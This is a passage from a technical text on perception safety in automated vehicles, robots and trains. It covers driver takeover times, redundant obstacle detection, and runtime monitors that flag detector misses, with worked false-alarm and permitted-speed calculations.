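A car can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, but how long this takes depends greatly on the driver and the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that let the driver do something else until the system asks for help. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites covers 520 cases, with average times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

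At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds. The pedestrian in the earlier example steps out only 26 metres ahead, and the car must brake within 0.9 seconds, so even an average driver would respond too late. A fair number of drivers need much more time than the average, which is why Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average driver.

Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 97 metres. Some studies in the review found this too short for drivers to understand the situation, and the suggested times range from 5 to 15 seconds. More time usually helps, but if the request comes very early, the driver may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. The right warning time also depends on driving conditions. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

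Cars on the road may give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving their lane. A missed pedestrian is worse, because nothing prompts the software to issue a request.

Drivers who are already watching the road can act without a warning. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, and examined 6,206 of the rest. They measured danger by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

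In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The researchers estimated that about three quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds.

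The 78.5% means that a change of control does not immediately make the car safe. The car still needs enough distance for the driver to react and for the braking to take effect. The figure doesn't mean that drivers made things worse, because they tend to take over when a situation is already deteriorating, and it would often have continued to deteriorate if they had done nothing.

The same data contain some evidence for human supervision. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the vehicle was clearly relevant in the video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. The recordings do not show whether a sensor, a tracker or something else caused this, but the drivers noticed the danger and intervened. The collection includes only takeovers, so it cannot show how often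 drivers failed to notice a danger, as the operator in Tempe did while looking at her phone.

Handing over to the driver is reasonable when the driver is able to respond and the system can predict its limit well in advance, for example at the end of a mapped motorway section. It is a poor response to an obstacle that the detector has just missed.

### Treating every object as a person

The car could avoid relying on the detector's classes by assuming that anything it cannot identify is a person. Cruise's software treated the "occupied space" in front of the car this way. The assumption led to the right action, but it would have been more useful if the car had responded earlier.

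To be safe in every case, the car would also have to assume that a person may be standing in any space it cannot see, such as the gap behind a parked van. The cost depends on how close that space is to the car's path. If a person comes into view and needs t seconds to reach the path, the car must either pass before she gets there or be able to stop in time. The highest speed at which it can always do one or the other is

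highest speed = 2 × a × (t − L),

where a is the car's deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes. This ignores the length of the car, so it is slightly optimistic. Take a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and the 0.4 seconds of processing that Feifel and colleagues allowed.

| Distance from hidden space to the car's path | Time to reach the path | Highest speed |
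|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.9 s | 74 km/h |
| 1 m | 0.6 s | 11 km/h |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 s | None |

At half a metre, she is in the path before the brakes act, so contact is possible at any speed, although a very slow car would do little harm. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a car that followed this rule strictly would make very little progress. It might also have to brake whenever a new hidden space came into view, with all the risks of braking in traffic. Human drivers accept some risk on such streets and use clues, such as a ball rolling into the road, to decide when to slow down.

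### A robot cell where the rule works

In a factory, the same assumption can be practical. In The Robot Report, Clara Vu, the technology chief of Veo Robotics, describes the company's FreeMove system, which lets people work near full-sized industrial robots. Because she works for the company, her article explains the design but is not an independent test.

Sensors around the work area measure distances with infrared light. Dark clothing may reflect too little of it, so the legs of someone in dark jeans can be invisible to the sensors. A system that treated the lack of a reflection as empty space would then let the robot move into them. FreeMove instead sorts space into three states:

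- **Empty:** the sensors can detect something behind it.
- **Occupied:** the sensors detect something in it.
- **Unknown:** the sensors receive no reflection from it and cannot detect anything behind it.

The system treats unknown space as occupied, including space hidden behind the robot's arm. It also treats any object large enough to contain a person as a person, unless the people who set up the cell have labelled the object as a workpiece. The system therefore requires positive evidence that space is empty, much as the lidar checker in certified control does.

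As with the light curtain, the required distance depends on how far a person can move before the machine stops, but here it must also include any distance the robot moves towards them. A person moving at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres if the robot takes half a second to stop. Keeping a metre or two clear is feasible in a cell planned around the robot, but seldom on a pavement or a road.

The system still has to be right about which space is empty and which objects are workpieces, so Vu overstates the case in writing that the approach never gives it a chance to fail to recognise a human. But most of its errors should lead to a stop. If someone leaves an unlabelled cart next to the robot, the robot waits and the factory loses some production. Under the standard for this kind of operation, a stationary robot counts as safe.

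### A freight train that can stop for any disagreement

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska argue for stopping on a railway in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023). They consider a freight train with no staff on board, travelling at up to 120 km/h on an ordinary open network. They chose this speed limit because they knew of no reliable failure rates for camera-based obstacle detection on faster trains. The target is fewer than one missed obstacle in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). A passenger train might need a stricter target, because a collision would endanger more people.

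The design has three modules with two channels each. Each channel has its own camera. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks would also be allowed. The decisions work as follows:

1. If either channel in a module detects an obstacle, the module reports one.
2. If the three modules do not all agree, the train brakes immediately.
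3. The train drives on only if all three modules report a clear track.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels in a module miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. The rate at which all three modules miss an obstacle is then

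(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times better than the target. With only one module, the same inputs give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is over 1,000 times too high. The paper itself gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this case, which does not match its inputs, but the discrepancy does not affect the result for three modules.

Meeting the target therefore depends on the modules failing independently. If the other two modules shared one in 1,300 of a module's misses, the train would no longer meet it. The team proposes a statistical test for the two channels of a module. The test identifies the pixels that were decisive for each channel's classification and checks whether the two sets are related. This could expose channels that work in a similar way. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object on grey ballast, because there is little contrast between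 them.

Fog and snow can affect all the cameras at once. The team relies on the cameras to detect that their images are blank or full of noise, and expects at least one channel in a module to raise a fault, which stops the train. This expectation is reasonable for a white-out but less convincing for light mist, when a person far down the track may disappear from a picture that otherwise looks normal.

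The calculation also leaves out unneeded stops, because its model assumes there is always an obstacle on the track. Suppose that each of the six channels wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in a million, at ten images a second. If these errors were independent, the train would brake unnecessarily about once every four and a half hours. A railway might find that expensive, but it would seldom be dangerous, because signalling is supposed to keep other trains out of the section where the train has stopped.

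### Why a stop is safe in these places

The robot and the train can both default to stopping because people have arranged their surroundings in advance. The factory decides what belongs in the cell, and the railway decides which trains may enter a section of track. An unneeded stop therefore mainly causes delay. In the braking rule, C_brake is low and roughly the same wherever the machine operates, so designers can set a threshold close to zero before the machine runs.

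The machine can then choose its response without understanding the scene and carry it out without the cameras. A car can brake the same way, but nobody keeps the road behind it clear or guarantees that an ambulance will not need the junction where it stops.

Even on a railway, stopping is not always safe. A false alarm in open country delays a train by a few minutes, but stopping in a tunnel with a fire on board puts the people on the train in greater danger.

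## Monitors that check whether the detections are right

The factory robot and the freight train can stop on weak evidence because an unneeded stop does little harm. A car needs better evidence before it brakes. Researchers have tried to provide that evidence with correctness monitors, which estimate at run time whether the detector's present output is right. These monitors differ mainly in the evidence they use, which can be the detector's confidence scores, the activity inside its network, its output over several frames, a second sensor or a second model.

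Two rates determine how useful a monitor is. Its recall is the share of the detector's errors that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because developers can always raise recall by accepting more false alarms. For example, a monitor would have perfect recall if it flagged every frame.

### Confidence scores

The simplest monitor flags a frame when its highest confidence score is low. In the lidar test by Yatbaz and colleagues, this rule did worse than guessing. Using camera images, Keser and Knoll (2026) found in *LFA* that a trained monitor can make better use of confidence scores. They ran two detectors on labelled street scenes and marked a frame as an error if the detector had missed at least one vehicle or person. They trained a classifier to identify these frames from the confidence scores alone. Its AUROC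 was between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing.

A trained classifier presumably does better because it can learn patterns other than a low top score. For example, many middling scores may indicate a crowded street, where the detector tends to miss someone. But the classifier still has no direct evidence of a person if the detector formed no box for them. At the threshold used in the test, it failed to flag 17% to 42% of the frames with a miss. Uncertainty estimates have the same gap when they apply only to boxes the detector has already formed.

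### Activity inside the network

A missed pedestrian may leave no box and still affect the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its output, called activations. Keser and Knoll's own monitor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), uses these. Both of their detectors process an image in four stages, of which the early ones respond to fine detail and the later ones to larger patterns, such as whole objects. LFA works as follows:

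1. It averages each type of activation over the whole image, which leaves between 256 and 2,048 numbers for each stage.
2. It converts the four lists to the same length.
3. A small network learns how much weight to give each stage and combines them.
4. A final classifier labels the frame as "error" or "no error".

The table compares LFA with the monitor that uses only confidence scores. KITTI is a set of 7,481 urban street images, and BDD100K is a larger set with more varied weather and light. Faster R-CNN is an older type of detector, and DETR is a detector that uses a transformer.

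| Dataset and detector | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, LFA | Error frames not flagged, confidence | Error frames not flagged, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.91 | 18% | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 31% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 42% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 | 17% | 3% |

The 3% in the last row looks like the best result, but it must come with many false alarms. AUROC equals a monitor's average recall over all possible false alarm rates. If LFA flags 96.9% of error frames at a false alarm rate of f, it flags at least as many at every higher rate, so

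AUROC ≥ 0.969 × (1 − f).

An AUROC of 0.716 implies that LFA flagged at least 26% of the good frames, and it probably flagged many more.

LFA gave the most weight to the second stage on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K. The most useful stage thus depends on the streets and the weather, and a monitor trained in one place may weight the stages badly in another. Keser and Knoll trained and tested each monitor on the same dataset, so they did not measure this effect.

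TRIM, the lidar monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues, also uses activations but tracks them over time. For each type of activation, it calculates the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network looks for patterns in these statistics over a short series of frames. The best version used four frames and only the detector's early and middle layers. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor with a single frame.

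| Share of frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Share of good frames that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, TRIM flags about 870 of the 918 test frames that contain a miss and about 3,870 of the 5,101 that do not. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. When there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 4%, but only a fifth of the frames pass without one. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM alongside other evidence, not as an alarm by itself.

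They also tested whether TRIM could predict misses. A version that used all three groups of layers predicted a miss half a second ahead about as well as it recognised one in the current frame. This would be useful if it warned the car before the detector failed. However, the team notes that some of the success may come from misses that last, since a detector that is already missing a pedestrian will probably still be missing her half a second later.

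### Consistency over time

Some monitors check whether a network's successive outputs are consistent, without examining its internal workings. In FAME, the framework in *Taming Silent Failures*, engineers write a safety rule in a formal language, and software turns it into a small monitoring program. The rule in the experiment required that, while an object classified as a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead, the detector's confidence score for it stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Checking this took less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed.

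The team tested a camera detector in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones that included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult runs, the detector failed to meet the safety requirement and gave no error signal. The monitor caught 29 of these 31 failures. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a nearby tracked pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area.

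In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the monitor's rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians. The paper proposes adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never have the label "statue". But a monitor could check this only if it had the ground truth, and neither rule would help with a pedestrian the detector never reports.

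The 94% catch rate probably overstates how well the monitor works, because the team used the same rule to build the monitor and to define a failure. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run, according to the paper. If each run lasted a minute, that would mean up to about two false alarms an hour.

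A monitor can also test whether an object's movement is physically possible. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, predict each object's next position from its speed and direction. Their monitor raises an alarm if the object appears too far from that position, or if its speed changes faster than 7 metres per second squared. When they added errors to correct object lists in a simulator, the monitor caught more than 95% of occasional position errors larger than 0.4 metres.

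The monitor could not detect a constant position error, because an object always reported a metre too far to the left still appears to move plausibly. It reliably caught brief speed errors above 2 metres a second, but lasting ones only above 6 metres a second, twice the size that the team considers dangerous. Consistency checks are therefore best at finding brief errors, which the tracker can often compensate for anyway, and can miss the lasting errors that are more likely to cause a crash.

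### A second sensor

A second sensor can expose a lasting error, provided that it does not share the error. The same paper describes a simple way to compare a list of objects with lidar points. The monitor divides the ground around the car into square cells and estimates from the points how likely each cell is to contain something. It then calculates

conflict = probability that the cell is occupied × (0 if a reported object covers the cell, 1 if none does)

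and flags a missed detection where the conflict exceeds 0.8.

The difficulty is that the road reflects laser pulses too. If the monitor keeps the points from the road, it reports obstacles everywhere, and if it removes too many points, it may remove a person. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, deal with this in four steps:

1. Starting from the lowest laser beams, the monitor treats points as road while the slope between neighbouring points stays below about 5 degrees.
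2. It keeps every point that is clearly above the road and low enough for the car to hit.
3. For doubtful points, such as those on the lower part of a car, it uses two neural networks, one with lidar data and one with camera images. These networks can save a doubtful point, but they cannot remove a clear one.
4. It marks the cells that contain the remaining points as occupied and compares them with the object list.

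The third step limits the harm from the networks' errors. If a network fails to recognise a cyclist, it still cannot remove her from the grid when her points are clearly above the road.

The team tested the monitor on recorded drives, using only the part of the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. This zone contained 3,046 labelled objects. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the main detector missed 90 of them. With a threshold of 0.3, it missed 34, including a cyclist in plain view. When the monitor checked the detector's output, the number of missed objects fell to 4 at every threshold. All four were largely hidden behind a nearer vehicle that the monitor had detected.

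At the 0.5 threshold, the monitor also raised the number of false objects from 9 to 62. Most of the examples the team shows were caused by real things that were not obstacles on the road, such as overhanging branches, roadside bushes and spray behind a car. The team reports that false alarms made up less than 2% of all reported objects, but this does not show how many unneeded stops they would cause in an hour of driving.

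These are the strongest results of any monitor in this section, but the test was fairly lenient. An object counted as found if a single occupied cell touched its labelled box. The main detector also used lidar, so the experiment compared two programs that relied on the same sensor, and fog would affect both. If the main detector used a camera instead, the lidar would be a second sensor. The zone also left out the pavement, where a pedestrian may be walking towards the road.

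The lidar check also gives the position of the missed object, so the vehicle can compare that position with its planned path before it responds. Monitors that use activations, such as LFA and TRIM, flag a whole frame, so even a correct alarm may concern a parked car that the vehicle was not going to hit.

### A second model

Many machines have only cameras, and a monitor for them can run a second model on the same image. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) found that using another person detector as the second model adds little. The paper compared this with a model trained to find eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and lower legs. A hand or a head may be easy to recognise even when most of the body is hidden, so the monitor flags a missed detection when this model reports a body part that does not sufficiently overlap any reported person.

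They tested both versions on 11,691 everyday photographs from COCO with three types of detector. In each case, the second person detector had the same design as the first.

| Main detector | Images with a miss that a second person detector flags | Images with a miss that a body-part detector flags | False alarm rate, second person detector | False alarm rate, body-part detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
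| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

With Cascade R-CNN, the second person detector flagged 132 of the 3,903 images in which the first had missed someone. The two networks learned the same task from the same images, and they mostly missed the same people. The body-part model had a different task, so its errors overlapped less with the main detector's. Training one network on both people and body parts worked better still, flagging 45 to 52% of the images with a miss, and it saves the computing time of a separate model.

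Even so, the monitor failed to flag about half of the images in which the main detectors missed someone. The main detectors were also fairly weak, because the team trained them on only 13,483 images, and they missed someone in roughly 30% of the test images. A stronger detector would miss fewer people, but those people might be harder for the body-part model to detect too.

### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

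Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), by Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, combines internal activations with a second model. Its second model is DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without human labels and does not look for people in particular. KGFP checks an image in five steps:

1. The detector, YOLOv8, processes the image, and KGFP takes its internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
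2. DINO processes the same image and summarises it in 768 numbers.
3. KGFP adds information from DINO's summary to the detector's features. Two small networks then convert the combined features and the original summary into two lists of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*.
4. It calculates how similar the lists are: similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|). The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
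5. It accepts the image if the similarity is above 0.843 and rejects it otherwise.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained KGFP on COCO photographs that contained people. Training made the two lists more similar for images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone and less similar for images in which it had missed someone. They set the threshold so that KGFP would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

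Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never reach a similarity of 0.843, so an image that produces meaningless features should lead to a rejection, which is a sensible default.

YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the 10,777 labelled people in 2,693 test photographs. Among the photographs that KGFP accepted, it found 84.5% of the people. The monitor raised this rate by excluding difficult images, along with the people in them, from the count. It did not change any detections. A website that sorts photographs can set the difficult ones aside for a human, but a car that rejects a camera frame is still moving and must respond to whatever is in front of it.

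The value of the result therefore depends on how much KGFP rejects, which the paper does not report. Its figures do set a minimum. The detector found 64.3% of all the people. Even if every one of them was in an accepted image, they made up 84.5% of the people in those images. The accepted images thus contained at most

0.643 ÷ 0.845 = 0.76

of all the people, and the rejected images contained at least 24%. The true share is probably higher, because the detector must have found some people in the rejected images as well. If it found 40% of them, for example, the rejected images contained 45% of all the people. The share of images may be lower than the share of people, since crowded photographs are more likely to include a miss.

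By the same calculation, at least 67% of the people whom YOLOv8 missed were in images that KGFP rejected, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. That is a much better combination than TRIM achieved with lidar, although photographs and lidar scans of traffic are hard to compare. Methods that only test whether an image looks unfamiliar check the conditions rather than the detections, and a detector can easily miss someone in an ordinary photograph. These methods barely improved on the detector, with recall of 65.1 to 65.5% among the images they accepted.

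KGFP was much less effective under distribution shift, when the images differed from its training images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested it on six other kinds of image with the same threshold.

| Images | People found, all images | People found, accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% |
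| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of the six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for new kinds of image too, but its own results contradict this. The results for bad weather matter most, because a car will rarely encounter cartoons. The detector still missed 29% of the people in the bad-weather images that KGFP accepted. The results for cartoons and tattoos also show that the default is unreliable. The detector missed most of the people in these images, and KGFP still accepted many of the images where it missed people.

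KGFP has two further drawbacks for use in a car. It does not indicate where in the image the missed person is, and it has to run DINO as well as the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay this adds. They suggest checking only some of the frames in a video, which would save computing time but raise the alarm later.

### How many alarms would be false

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but dangerous misses are rare and a camera produces a great many frames. Suppose that a detector processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and makes a dangerous miss in one frame out of 10,000. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would then raise about 3 true alarms and 1,800 false ones every hour. If p is the share of frames with a dangerous miss, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

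r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p)) ≈ 0.0018,

or about one in 560.

The table repeats the calculation for other monitors. The first two rows use measured rates, but the tests used different data and a broader definition of an error, so these rows show only the rough scale. The last three rows are hypothetical.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | True alarms an hour | False alarms an hour | Alarms that are right |
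|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM, from Yatbaz and colleagues | 80% | 50% | 2.9 | 18,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Body parts with FCOS, from Schwaiger and colleagues | 44% | 6.3% | 1.6 | 2,300 | 1 in 1,450 |
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 3.2 | 1,800 | 1 in 560 |
| Fifty times fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 3.2 | 36 | 1 in 12 |
| One false alarm an hour | 90% | 0.003% | 3.2 | 1 | 3 in 4 |

At this miss rate, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add less than one true alarm every two hours, so the false alarm rate matters far more.

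These figures are rough because they treat every frame as a separate event. Real errors come in runs, like the 12 frames of glare in the FAME experiment. If every dangerous miss lasted 12 frames, the 3.6 missed frames an hour would be one event every 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the false alarms also came in runs of 12, there would be 150 an hour, or one every 24 seconds. The interruptions would be fewer and longer, but the false ones would still outnumber the true ones by hundreds to one.

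The share of alarms that are right also depends on the conditions. On a wet night, the detector might make a dangerous miss in one frame out of 100. With the same monitor, about 15% of alarms would then be right, provided that the rain did not also cause more false alarms.

Connecting such an alarm directly to the brakes would do more harm than good in traffic. With the harm values from the earlier braking example, braking at every alarm with another car close behind would prevent at most about 3,200 units of harm an hour and cause 180,000. On an empty road it would cause only 1,800, but the car would brake every two seconds and hardly move. Even a factory robot would get little work done if it stopped that often.

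An alarm of this quality can still be useful if the response is mild. *Taming Silent Failures* suggests that a car could slow down, leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and alert the driver. Developers can also retrain the detector on the flagged frames. Hard braking needs further evidence, such as a lidar check that finds an object in the car's path.

### When a better controller makes the monitor worse

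*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed in a simulator that retraining the rest of a system can change its monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations the monitor resolves. Developers therefore cannot assume that a coverage figure measured once will still hold after they improve the rest of the system.

Their car had a neural network that drove it directly from sensor data, without a separate obstacle detector. A monitor without machine learning used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked when a crash seemed close. The team saved five versions of the driving network at different stages of training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios. They first recorded each trip without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed it and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds. The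 share of crashes that it prevented was its coverage, so

crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage).

The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

| Traffic and version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal traffic, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
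| Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. Further training had taught the network to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too difficult for the monitor. To keep the whole car as safe as it was with the second version, the monitor would have needed coverage of at least 66%, but it reached only 60%.

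The monitor still made every version safer than it would have been alone. But combining the new version's crash rate with the old coverage would have predicted too few crashes, an average of 0.107 per km across the four traffic conditions, when the actual figure was 0.174.

The simulated cars were far worse than any car on the road, and the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues therefore offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, and do not estimate how common it is. The effect could well occur with monitors for obstacle detectors too. If developers retrain a detector on the frames that its monitor flagged, they remove the errors that the monitor was good at finding. Monitors such as LFA, TRIM and KGFP depend even more closely on the detector, because they were trained on the activations of one version of it. Developers who update the detector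 therefore need to retest it with its monitor, and may have to retrain the monitor.

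## Monitors that check the operation instead

A correctness monitor has to check whether the detector is right in every frame. At ten frames a second, even a low false alarm rate produces so many false alarms that the true ones are hard to pick out. An operation monitor instead checks whether operating conditions and the behaviour of the whole machine stay within limits that engineers set in advance. These limits describe the conditions and behaviour for which tests found the detector good enough.

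In the earlier example of the car at 50 km/h and the pedestrian behind the van, a correctness monitor would need some sign that the pedestrian is missing from the list of objects. An operation monitor would check that it is daylight, that the camera lens is clean and that the car is driving no faster than the daylight tests support. If all three conditions hold, the operation monitor raises no alarm, even if the detector misses her. The designers have accepted some misses in advance, so safety depends on how well they measured the miss rate and on whether the permitted speed leaves enough room for a late detection.

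In return, monitoring is easier because fog or darkness usually lasts for minutes or hours. The monitor can average its readings over several seconds, whereas waiting that long to confirm a missed pedestrian would use up the whole braking distance.

### Conditions and behaviour

Operation monitors take two forms. A condition monitor tracks the surroundings and the machine's health, including place, light, weather, speed, dirt on the lens and whether the camera images resemble the training images. A behaviour monitor tracks what the machine as a whole is doing, such as how close it is to an obstacle or whether it is nearing a state it cannot recover from.

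Behaviour monitors are older than neural networks. Examples include the brake monitor on a mechanical press and the wheel-slip check that stopped the Cruise robotaxi. Such monitors can act late, as the wheel-slip check did, because they can only detect behaviour that has already gone wrong.

Condition monitors can act earlier, but they need limits set for the detector as well as the vehicle. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines a separate ODD for each layer of an aircraft's design, down to the learned component. A car's ODD might include all night driving because its headlights and brakes work at night, while its camera detector is good enough only on lit streets. A monitor that checked only the car's ODD would let the car rely on the detector on unlit roads at night.

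### Building a condition monitor

Engineers can build a condition monitor in five steps:

1. They write the ODD as limits on things that a sensor can measure.
2. They choose signals that do not come from the detector.
3. They measure the detector's miss rate separately in each region of the ODD, such as day, night and fog.
4. They set a permitted speed for each region.
5. They add a margin, so that the machine slows down before it leaves a region.

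*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first two steps. The detector in this example finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD limits three numbers for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, descend at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply these numbers in flight, so the monitor needs no camera and consists of a few comparisons that engineers can verify.

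The written ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The dataset did not record the weather, so the monitor could not check this condition, and a condition in the ODD gives no protection if no sensor measures it.

For a car, signals independent of the detector could include the clock, a rain sensor, the map, a weather service and the amount of laser light that fog scatters back to the lidar. The detector's own output is a poor guide to driving conditions because a short list of objects could mean either thick fog or an empty road.

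Sometimes engineers do not know where the limits should be. Cheng and colleagues describe a way to learn them by running the finished system in a simulator and treating it as a black box. A formal safety requirement determines which runs count as failures, and an algorithm learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, that separates safe conditions from unsafe ones. The requirement can refer to facts that the system cannot observe, such as a pedestrian's true position. Developers need this ground truth only while the tree is being learned. On the road, where ground truth is unavailable, the tree uses only signals that the car has. The simulator's accuracy still limits the tree's. If simulated fog affects the simulated camera less than real fog affects a real one, the tree will classify some unsafe conditions as safe.

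### Permitted speeds for day, night and fog

As an illustration, suppose developers drive a car towards a pedestrian dummy many times in each condition. An approach fails if the tracker has no confirmed track of the dummy by the time the car is a given distance from it. The developers accept a condition only if they are confident that fewer than 1% of approaches fail. A real car would need a far stricter limit.

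The measured failure rate may be too low by chance, so the developers add an allowance for sampling error. Salvi and colleagues use a standard formula of this kind. With a measured rate m, n approaches and 99% confidence, it gives

allowance = 2.58 × √(m × (1 − m) ÷ n).

The permitted speed v is the highest speed from which the car can stop within the tested distance. With a delay of 0.7 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared,

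distance = 0.7 × v + v² ÷ 14.

| Condition | Tested distance | Approaches | Failures | Failure rate | Rate with allowance | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 m | 10,000 | 70 | 0.70% | 0.92% | 88 km/h |
| Night, lit street | 30 m | 4,000 | 24 | 0.60% | 0.92% | 58 km/h |
| Fog | 12 m | 500 | 3 | 0.60% | 1.49% | None yet |

The detector failed as often in fog at 12 metres as at night at 30 metres, but 500 approaches are too few to show that the true failure rate is below 1%. If the rate stayed the same over 4,000 approaches, the developers could permit 32 km/h in fog. Until then, fog is outside the ODD because there have been too few tests to show that the detector is good enough there.

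Stricter limits require much more testing. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one approach in 100,000 fails, the developers would need about 460,000 approaches without a single failure in each region. Using fewer regions reduces the testing, but a large region can hide conditions where failures are more common. For example, a good average for "night" might come mostly from well-lit crossings and be a poor guide to performance on a dark side street.

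The last step is to set the margin. A car that meets fog at 88 km/h has to slow to 32 km/h. If the monitor takes three seconds to confirm the fog and the car then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the car travels about 200 metres before it reaches that speed. From the night-time limit of 58 km/h, it travels about 94 metres. The monitor therefore has to detect fog well ahead of the car, or the car has to slow down as soon as fog becomes likely. Engineers would also set one visibility limit for slowing down and a higher one for speeding up again, so that the car does not keep changing speed at the edge of a fog bank.

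### A condition monitor that people can read

A detector may have trouble with combinations of conditions that are less obvious than day, night or fog. Salvi and colleagues used an algorithm to find these combinations. They ran a ready-made detector on 6,127 street images and recorded whether the detector missed anything in each one, along with the weather, the type of street, the time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur.

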